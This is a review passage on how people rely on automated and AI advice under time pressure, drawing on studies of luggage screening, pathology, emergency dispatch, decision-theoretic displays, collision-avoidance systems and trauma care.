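Searching luggage for weapons is a different kind of task, because someone who sees a knife can be sure of the answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices X-ray images of bags and 5 or 10 seconds for each. Participants viewed each image through a small window they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much they searched. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag held a threat.

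Participants were 90.4 percent accurate with 10 seconds and 83.7 percent accurate with 5, and most of the extra mistakes were missed weapons. They did slightly worse with the aid than without it, at 86.3 against 88.3 percent. When a bag held no weapon, they searched less of it with the aid. Time pressure did not make them rely on the aid more. Rieger and colleagues point out that participants working alone were better than the aid, so it made sense not to rely on it heavily. They also note that earlier studies by Rice and colleagues did find greater reliance under time pressure, but used much tighter time limits. In those studies, the extra reliance helped people whose aid was highly reliable and hurt those whose aid was not.

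Rieger and Manzey also ran two luggage experiments, published in 2022, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. In the first, the aid gave its advice before people looked at the bag, and time pressure hurt performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after they had looked, and time pressure hurt only those working without the aid. In most conditions, people using the aid did worse than it would have done alone, so they rejected a good deal of correct advice.

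Later researchers have cited these experiments for opposite conclusions. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites them as evidence that people rely less on an aid when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a sign that people may rely on it too much. The second paper also describes a more direct test by Tatasciore and Loft, in which participants accepted or rejected an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Participants caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

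### Experts under a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time seeing estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

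The AI's estimates reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts also gave the advice more weight with the time limit, averaging 0.55 compared with 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). This measure compares two estimates made two weeks apart, so some of the difference between them may be ordinary inconsistency.

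Laboratories need at least 25 percent tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers also counted how often wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of that threshold. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent each. Time pressure may have made these errors larger, though not more frequent, because the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 widely scattered judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

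The experts' estimates mostly stayed on the same side of the 25 percent line. In 67 of 560 judgements, the experts followed the AI across the line, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones. So although their estimates improved on average, their decisions at the line, which is the point that matters for the test, did not.

Salatino and colleagues studied 36 military cadets and officers who played drone operators. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of those where they had to weigh harm to civilians against danger to allied troops. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI advice on these rates. They don't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment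 can't show whether time pressure increased over-reliance.

Participants felt less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. These changes are small, but they matter in a system whose main safeguard is a person who takes responsibility for the decision.

### Wrong advice without a tight limit

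Experts follow wrong advice even when time isn't especially short. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

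| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced readers lost 37 percentage points of accuracy and the least experienced lost 60. Even the most experienced were then wrong more than half the time. As Sánchez notes, the advice in the experiment was wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would do so in practice.

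Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six cases and could consult a language model when they chose. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

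In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

People can also make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71 percent without its help and 39 percent with it.

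### Alerts that dispatchers did not use

Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller tells them, often within a minute or two. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which a machine-learning model monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers saw an alert for a randomly chosen subset of the calls that the model flagged as suspected arrests. They had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician at once if they accepted the alert.

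The trial included 654 calls with confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, they took an average of about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. The alert came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, so they could have acted sooner in many calls. In 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert, they never recognised the arrest.

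This is under-reliance, but it is understandable. Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers, but about 82 percent of its alerts were false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have found 54 more arrests over the 16 months and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That many extra responses may be reasonable for a condition that kills within minutes, but an individual dispatcher mostly sees the false alarms.

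The trial provides only limited evidence about haste. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The trial also had no comparison group of dispatchers with more time. The alert was short and easy to see, so the time or effort needed to read it is probably not why dispatchers ignored it. Distrust after many false alarms seems more likely.

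Physicians working through written cases can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76 percent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments below tested ordinary members of the public or novices.

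| Experiment | Advice right | People right without it | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, faces | 92.3% | About 65% | More switching to the aid's answer |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 85% | 88.3% | No greater dependence |
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | 58.3% | About 62% in the second experiment | More wrong advice followed |
| Haduong and Smith, reviews | 50% | About 55% | Less right advice used, more wrong advice followed |

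The aid's reliability explains part of the pattern. Hurried people turned to the facial recognition system, which was much better than they were, but not to the luggage aid, which was slightly worse. Yet in the last two experiments, haste led people to accept more wrong advice even though the advice was no better than their own judgement. Their beliefs about the aid may matter more than its actual accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that their model was 85 percent accurate, and Haduong and Smith's participants received no feedback showing how often the AI was wrong.

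The task also matters, because wrong advice is easier to spot in some tasks than in others. A knife can be visible in a luggage scan, but nothing in a hotel review shows for certain that it is fake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an aid more when its output is harder to verify. However, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found no significant difference when they made a task more complex with longer lists of drugs and interruptions. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in simulated cases, some with false alerts about safe drugs. Students left out the safe drug in 64 percent of the cases with false alerts, compared with 7 percent of cases without alerts. People may not check advice even when they have the time and means to do so. These students had access to a reliable drug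 reference throughout, and the instructions told them to check it.

It is harder to say how much expertise protects people from haste, because none of these studies gave experts and lay people the same task under the same time limits. The pathologists kept to their own judgement more than expected under the anchoring account, but they had already judged the same images without advice. The radiologists, who saw the suggestion first, followed it far more often. This difference may come as much from when they saw the advice, the difficulty of the images or the trust built by ten correct suggestions as from their skill.

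Whether a hurried person should rely more on an advisor also depends on how much time they have. The luggage aid was right 85 percent of the time. Unaided people were right about 90 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds, so they had little reason to follow the aid when they disagreed with it. With 5 seconds, their accuracy fell to about 84 percent, roughly the same as the aid's. A designer should therefore compare the advisor with unaided people working under the same time limit, because comparing it with unhurried people will make it look less useful than it is in an emergency.

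## Calculating whether more information is worth the delay

Accurate advice can still do harm if it takes too long to read. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) shows how to calculate whether a piece of information is worth the time it takes. Horvitz and Barry developed the method for flight engineers at NASA Mission Control in Houston, who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines.

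If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide whether to keep the engine running, stop it or send its fuel to other engines. A faulty engine left running could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too early could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed and force it to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' main screen was crowded with readings from five engine systems, and they had to open other screens to see trends.

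### What an action is worth at a given time

The method starts from utility, a number that expresses how good an outcome is. Here the utility u depends on the action A, the true cause of the problem H, and the time t at which someone acts. Nobody knows the cause for certain, so the expected utility of an action averages over the possible causes, weighting each by its probability given the evidence E:

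EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish urgency, where every further delay does some harm, from a deadline, where delay does almost no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. People may also face a deadline without knowing when it will come.

Horvitz and Seiver measured the loss from waiting by subtracting the expected utility of the best action later from that of the best action now. They applied this method to an unconscious motorcyclist at the scene of an accident. The most likely problem was a severe permanent brain injury, for which fast treatment usually makes little difference. An advisor that named only this injury would have left out the 10 percent chance of bleeding inside the skull, which made it urgent to get the patient to a trauma centre.

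### The value of showing information

Suppose the advisor has every sensor reading and the engineer has seen only some of them. To decide whether to show another reading, the advisor works out what the engineer would do without it and what they would do after seeing it. It then uses all the evidence to calculate the expected utility of both actions. The difference is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI:

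EVRI = EU(action chosen with the reading) − EU(action chosen without it)

The EVRI is zero if the engineer would do the same thing with or without the reading. It can be negative, because a correct reading that conflicts with the rest of the evidence can lead the engineer to the wrong action.

Reading takes time, so the net value compares a later action with an earlier one:

Net EVRI = EU(action chosen with the reading, later) − EU(action chosen without it, sooner)

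Both formulas assume that the engineer draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. Real users may misunderstand advice or ignore it. The expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, therefore uses the probability of each action the user might take:

EVDI = Σ p(A | shown) × EU(A, later) − Σ p(A | not shown) × EU(A, sooner)

The expected utilities still come from all of the advisor's evidence. This version is the most useful for an advisor because it allows for both over-reliance and under-reliance. It also applies to recommendations, since the "information" can be the advisor's own conclusion.

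To predict what less experienced engineers would believe, Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to start from the full diagnostic model and remove the distinctions that trainees don't make. The trainers found this fairly easy. Predicting actions from those beliefs was harder, because people don't always choose what their beliefs imply is best. One approach assumed that they do, while a more cautious one assumed only that the better an action looks to people, the more likely they are to choose it.

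### What Vista displayed

The second version of Vista, the system for the Shuttle engineers, went into service at Mission Control in 1993 and used simpler rules than these formulas. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes its displays. One bar chart showed the probability of each possible fault. Another compared the expected utility of four actions: continuing, stopping, and switching to either of two backup configurations. Each engine also had a panel of readings, which the system could show as a short summary or in full detail. If the probability of a fault passed a threshold, the system replaced the summary with a detailed list of possible faults. Engineers could change the threshold and override the automatic choice of displays.

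*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier prototype that listed the faults twice, once ranked by probability and once by probability multiplied by the harm delay would cause. A fault like the motorcyclist's possible bleeding would rise towards the top of the second list.

Vista could also freeze its diagnosis once a fault became probable enough. Some faults produce a clear pattern at first and then look like something else, so the first diagnosis may be the best one. But freezing would preserve a wrong first diagnosis, and the designers of the TADMUS display found that naval officers held on to mistaken first judgments too long.

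Horvitz and Barry's prototype of the third version used EVRI itself to highlight the most valuable readings in colour. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but give no measurements of whether engineers made better or faster decisions with it.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a fault has two possible causes, and the user can take one of two actions.

| Action | Utility if cause 1 is true | Utility if cause 2 is true |
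|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 |
| A2 | 40 | 90 |

The user thinks cause 1 has a probability of 0.7. The user therefore values A1 at 0.7 × 100 = 70 and A2 at 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55, and would choose A1. The advisor has more evidence, which puts the probability of cause 1 at 0.3. On that evidence, A1 is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 and A2 is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 90 = 75. If the user could take in the evidence instantly, showing it would raise the value of the user's choice by 45 points, from 30 to 75.

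Suppose reading the evidence takes 10 seconds and always persuades the user. The advisor could instead say "Do A2", which takes 2 seconds, but users follow this only 80 percent of the time. Before subtracting the loss from delay, the recommendation is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 = 66.

| What the advisor does | Value before delay | If each second costs 1 point | If each second costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
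| Shows the evidence | 75 | 65 | 25 |
| Says "Do A2" | 66 | 64 | 56 |
| Stays silent | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Showing the evidence is the best choice only when each second of delay loses less than about 1.1 points. At 1 point per second, it is slightly better than giving the recommendation. From about 1.1 to 18 points per second, the recommendation is best. At 5 points, for example, it is far better than showing the evidence, which is worse than silence even though the evidence is correct and always persuades. Above 18 points, silence is best because even two seconds of reading lose more points than the advice gains.

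A deadline changes the result again. If delay did no harm for 8 seconds and then made both actions worthless, showing the evidence would be worth 0, giving the recommendation would be worth 66, and staying silent would be worth 30.

### When the advisor's probability is wrong

If the true probability of cause 1 is p, switching from A1 to A2 gains 90 − 150p points before subtracting any for delay, so A2 is better whenever p is below 0.6. The advisor's estimate of 0.3 can be well off without making its advice wrong, but the points gained by following the advice may then be fewer than those lost to the delay. The next table shows the results when each second of delay subtracts 1 point.

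| True probability of cause 1 | Shows the evidence | Says "Do A2" | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65 | 64 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 56 | 70 |

In the last row, the user was already right, and showing the evidence does the most harm because it always persuades the user. The recommendation does less harm, partly because one user in five ignores it. Whether the advisor's recommendations are worth giving depends on how often it makes this kind of mistake.

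In practice, someone who reads the evidence might notice that it is flawed and stick with A1. In the last row, they would have to notice this about three times in four for the evidence to score higher than the recommendation. If they lost 5 points per second, the evidence would score lower even if they always noticed the flaw, because they would lose 50 points while reading it.

The user may also have evidence the advisor lacks, such as a smell or a noise that no sensor picks up. If both started from even odds and then relied on separate evidence, their estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 would combine to a probability of 0.5. A2 would still be better, but by only 15 points.

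The formulas don't account for such knowledge, because they use the advisor's model as the "gold standard" for valuing every action. Horvitz and Barry recognised this problem and wanted future systems to estimate when a person was likely to understand a situation better than the computer.

The problem becomes more serious when the advisor also chooses what the user sees. Horvitz and Barry suggest, for example, showing the smallest set of readings that would lead the user to the action the model considers best. This saves time if the model is right. If it is wrong, the screen may leave out the reading that would have revealed the mistake. Their proposal also lets users easily ask for other readings, but someone with ten seconds left and no reason to suspect a mistake is unlikely to ask.

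### The advisor's own thinking time

If the user has to wait for advice, a second the advisor spends working it out delays the decision as much as a second the user spends reading it. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) considered a computer monitoring an intensive-care patient who is struggling to breathe. The longer it calculates, the more precise its diagnosis becomes, but the less any treatment can help. The overall value of its answer rises to a peak and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak. If the patient gets worse, the peak comes sooner, and a crude, fast method may do better than a slower, more precise one. When there is almost no time, a rule stored in advance may do better than any new calculation.

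It helps if the system can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) calls methods that can do this "anytime algorithms." Other methods need to know their time limit in advance and may have no answer if someone stops them early. That is risky in an emergency, where the time available is usually uncertain.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental medical advisor that repeatedly estimated whether a little more calculation was worth the delay. In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or low blood volume. Heart failure is treated by removing fluid from the body and low blood volume by adding it, so the wrong treatment could kill. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment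 for heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, Protos treated delay as more harmful and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had ruled out low blood volume. In this second case, waiting 115 seconds would have lost about 60 percent of the value of treating heart failure, compared with about 21 percent for 30 seconds.

Suppose the advisor in the worked example could analyse the evidence further before speaking. The extra analysis has an 80 percent chance of lowering the probability of cause 1 from 0.3 to 0.15, and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 0.9. In the second case the advisor would say "Do A1", which the user already wants to do. The analysis raises the expected value of a recommendation from 66 to 73.2 points, so it is worth waiting up to 7.2 seconds for it if each second of delay loses 1 point, but only up to 1.44 seconds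 if each second loses 5.

### Language models under a time limit

Today's language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) stopped several open models partway through maths and programming problems and asked for an answer. The models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, since their answers generally improved the later they were stopped. But on hard problems, a model stopped early often continued reasoning inside its answer, which could be up to ten times longer than usual. A model may therefore give a long answer even when the user asks for an immediate one.

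When Wu and colleagues told models to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30 percent. Performance fell by up to 60 percent when a correction to the problem arrived late in the reasoning, often because the model treated the correction as suspect. Telling the model that the correction was verified prevented this drop on easier maths problems. In an emergency, though, a new sensor reading may be wrong, so an advisor can't simply accept every update.

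A model that is usually right may still be too slow. In an experiment reported in *Engagement Process* (2026), a model trained only to answer maths problems correctly reached 78.6 percent accuracy. However, it succeeded within a limit of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models generate) only 28.4 percent of the time.

Models also keep track of time poorly. *AgentTime* (2026) cites research in which models made substantial errors in predicting how long they would run. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated a job offer with a time limit of 4 to 6 minutes. Agents running GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when told only the total time, and in 32 percent when told at each turn how much was left. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of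 turns, so they were able to negotiate. An advisor built on such a model needs the surrounding software to keep it informed of the time, although most of these negotiations failed even when the agents were told the time left at each turn.

The most recent models have the same difficulty when they must act in real time. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on web tasks and games that kept changing while the models reasoned. The best success rate was 44 percent. At a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of the tasks when the clock stopped during its reasoning and 14 percent when it kept running. More reasoning helped all six models tested with the clock stopped. With the clock running, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 to 8 percent but slightly helped another model. In a board game that allowed 10 seconds per move, one model spent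 12.5 seconds rechecking its first move. These models acted for themselves, often many times per task, so the scores don't measure how well they would advise a person. The results do suggest that an advisor should adjust its reasoning to the time available instead of always using the highest setting.

Researchers have begun to measure and improve how quickly models reach a good answer. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) cuts reasoning off at a series of token budgets and scores the answer at each. Its Anytime Index is the area under the curve of score against budget, as a share of the largest possible area. Showing GPT-oss-120B examples of good and poor reasoning of equal length raised its average index from 54.7 to 65.8 out of 100. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues,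 2025) trained a small model on maths problems by rewarding correct answers after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model did better at every budget than one trained with a standard method.

The Anytime Index gives equal weight to equal stretches of the token range, but in an emergency some stretches matter more than others. If a decision is worthless after ten seconds, a better answer at twenty adds nothing. Qi and colleagues' method can give some token budgets more weight than others, and a reward function for an advisor could base those weights on how the value of an answer changes over time.

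### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can stop in a crisis to work out how bad each second of delay is, so designers have to find out beforehand. For Vista, they surveyed the flight controllers who monitored the engines, and the resulting utilities reflected experienced controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. For Protos, Horvitz and Rutledge proposed asking people to imagine a treatment that would either cure them at once or kill them painlessly. The risk of death someone would accept to avoid waiting a given time for ordinary treatment shows how bad they consider the delay. In practice, an emergency physician supplied the medical judgements, and a patient might have weighed the risks differently.

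Small errors in these numbers can matter. In some cases, Protos recommended a different action after a slight change in how fast utility fell with time, and sometimes it calculated for longer when utility fell faster. Designers can at least check how much a number would have to change to alter the best choice. In the worked example, the recommendation is best if each second of delay loses anywhere between about 1.1 and 18 points, so a rough estimate may be enough.

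Reading time and compliance need to be measured with real users under realistic pressure. When each second of delay subtracts 1 point, showing the evidence scores only 1 point higher than giving the recommendation. If reading the evidence took 12 seconds instead of 10, or if users followed 85 percent of recommendations instead of 80, the recommendation would score higher. Compliance also varies from moment to moment, since people who feel sure of their own answer switch to the advisor's far less often than people who are guessing. It can also fall after repeated false alarms, an effect that a calculation for a single emergency leaves out.

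Horvitz and Barry worried about how much work it takes to model users, and hoped psychologists would measure the burden of reading extra information. For designers who lack these measurements, they suggested the simpler rule of showing extra information whenever it could change the best action. But in the worked example, an advisor following this rule would show the evidence even when each second of delay took away 5 points, leaving the user worse off than if the advisor had said nothing.

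## Recommending an action or describing the situation

A recommendation saves a hurried person the work of choosing an action, but if it is wrong, they may act on the mistake. Status information leaves them more work but gives them a better chance of noticing that something is wrong. The case for commands is strongest in the cockpit, where crews have followed commands from one automated system for decades.

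### Why pilots obey the collision system

Two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed get a nautical mile closer about every four seconds. When the resolution advisory sounds, the crew has only seconds left and may not be able to see the other aircraft. If they can, they must judge from a distant light whether it is above or below them and whether it is climbing. The collision-avoidance system calculates this from the two aircraft's signals and gives the crew a manoeuvre they can start at once.

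A command can also coordinate two crews, which a description of the traffic can't do. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their commands so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Suppose two crews know only that they are about to collide, and each climbs or descends at random. They will go the same way half the time. Now suppose they receive coordinated commands, and 95 percent of crews follow them while the other 5 percent do the opposite. Two crews that both disobey still go in opposite directions, so the aircraft go the same way only when one crew obeys and the other doesn't. This happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 of cases, or 9.5 percent. If 99 percent of crews follow the command, it falls to about 2 percent. Real crews don't choose at random, but each crew's best action does depend on what the other is about to do.

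The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Even then, they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, so a crew that can't safely follow an advisory to climb may stay level but may not descend. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others affected by the manoeuvre.

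Following an advisory also does little harm when the system is overcautious. An unnecessary advisory usually means a climb or descent of a few hundred feet, and under the rule crews must not leave their cleared path more than they have to. Ignoring a necessary advisory can kill everyone on board both aircraft.

The European Commission (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers to have either the current version of TCAS or its successor, ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa picks its advisories from tables that its designers computed in advance by weighing the likely outcomes of each manoeuvre, so it only has to look up the answer during an emergency.

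### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had the collision system, which gave them compatible commands. The 757 crew followed their command, but the Tupolev crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite of what the system commanded.

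*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. Learmount, in the aviation magazine Flight International, describes the sequence of events on the Tupolev.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller orders a descent |
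| 36 | System commands "descend" | System commands "climb", but the crew is already descending |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | System commands a faster descent | Still descending |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller about its descent | Still descending |
| 8 | | System commands a faster climb |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit transcript, in a BFU appendix, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another answers, "He is guiding us down." Learmount suggests that the controller's second order may have decided which instruction they followed. It came seven seconds after the system's command, from a person whose instructions pilots follow all day.

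The controller didn't know that the system had issued instructions. The 757 crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision. He had noticed the danger too late, and he was working alone because the company running the control centre had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light.

The aircraft, both flying at 36,000 feet, collided at 34,890 because the 757's crew obeyed the machine's command to descend while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. Under the controller's commands, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, while under the machine's, the Tupolev would have climbed and the 757 would have passed below.

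BFU names the Tupolev's descent against the system's command as an immediate cause, but it also blames international regulations, national regulations and operators' procedures that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Yet according to investigators quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design allowed for only one response to a resolution advisory, which was to follow it. Pilots had to know this, and nobody had made sure that they all did.

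If an AI advisor gives commands, the organization using it needs to decide in advance how they rank against commands from other sources. During a server outage, an engineer may hear "restart the database" from the AI advisor and "don't touch the database" from a manager on the phone. With a minute left, the engineer and manager don't have time to decide whose command takes priority, but their company could have done so well before the outage.

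Crews don't always follow even clear rules. In 2015, EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close together en route. In two of the seven most serious, a crew had failed to follow a resolution advisory, and EUROCONTROL concluded that only "Providence" had prevented a collision.

### Instructions for an untrained bystander

Emergency call handlers also give commands, often to people who have never faced anything similar. A caller says her husband has collapsed. The handler asks whether he is awake and whether he is breathing normally. If he is neither, the handler tells her to kneel beside him, put her hands on the centre of his chest and push hard and fast, then counts the rhythm aloud.

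Status information would be nearly useless here. "He is probably in cardiac arrest" may be correct, but it gives most callers nothing to do.

The two mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Chest compressions can hurt someone whose heart is still beating, and may break a rib, but someone in cardiac arrest who gets no compressions will probably die within minutes. The handler can therefore firmly tell the caller to start compressions even when the diagnosis is uncertain. The instruction should also be simple enough for a frightened person to carry out, which is one reason handlers often ask untrained callers to give compressions without rescue breaths.

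### Prompts for a trauma team

Trauma teams are experts, but they have a great deal to remember. Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011), in *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*, found that a team had to make a critical decision every 72 seconds, or about 25 in the first half hour. Their randomised trial at the Alfred Hospital, a trauma centre in Melbourne, tested whether computer prompts would reduce errors.

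AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), from a US government patient-safety website, describes a system that reads the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and other signs from the monitors, while a nurse enters what the team finds. More than 40 algorithms turn this information into prompts, which appear on a large overhead screen in order of urgency. A prompt might be to roll the patient over and examine the back, or to control external bleeding. The team may ignore a prompt, but the system then shows a menu of reasons for doing so, to make sure the omission is deliberate.

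Fitzgerald and colleagues compared 435 patients treated with the prompts, 436 treated without them over the same two years, and 300 treated before the trial began. Teams made an average of 2.13 errors per patient with the prompts, about 7 percent fewer than the 2.30 without them. The earlier group averaged 2.53. The share of patients treated without any error rose from 16.0 percent in the earlier group to 21.8 percent with the prompts, but other changes at the hospital between the two periods may explain some of that rise.

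In this trial, an "error" meant a departure from trauma care algorithms, and the prompts came from algorithms too. The result therefore shows mainly that teams followed the guidelines more closely when they saw reminders on a screen. That is useful if the guidelines are good, and two findings about patients suggest some benefit. Patients treated with prompts received less transfused blood, and 2.5 percent of them developed pneumonia from inhaling foreign material, compared with 5.3 percent of those treated without prompts in the same period. The pneumonia result only just reached statistical significance.

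In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026) observed 30 trauma cases at a hospital in Leipzig where a physician used a tablet-based advisor called TraumaFlow. They counted 74 recommendations that called for something the team had not yet done or that conflicted with what it was doing.

The team acted on 37 percent of the recommendations, including reminders to set up a second intravenous line and to finish the physical examination. Another 16 percent were inappropriate, most often advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. The remaining 47 percent received no action or discussion. In ten cases, the team did not give tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, although the patient might have needed it. The study had no comparison group for these decisions, and one researcher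 classified them while watching. Still, a team in a busy room can easily miss a recommendation on a tablet that only one person is holding. The Melbourne system displayed its prompts where everyone could see them and asked for a reason when the team did not follow one.

Most of these prompts remind experts of things they already know, and a physician can check a prompt such as "second intravenous line" by glancing at the patient's arms. The Melbourne trial provides less evidence about recommendations that a team would find hard to judge, and it did not test whether a plain display of the patient's condition would have worked as well.

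### Experiments that compared the two forms

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published the best-known direct comparison. Each of their 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can cause similar trouble but need opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The displays were accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others.

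Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots using inaccurate ones did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop was especially large with the command display and in icing conditions the pilots didn't know well. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can count on the aid being perfectly reliable. The study had only nine pilots per group, and its conclusion is stricter than the results require, since the best choice also depends on how often the aid is wrong.

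Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, isolated the effect of how AI advice is worded. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man in crisis might turn violent. Some participants had no advice. Others saw a language model's output, either as a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. For half of those with advice, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

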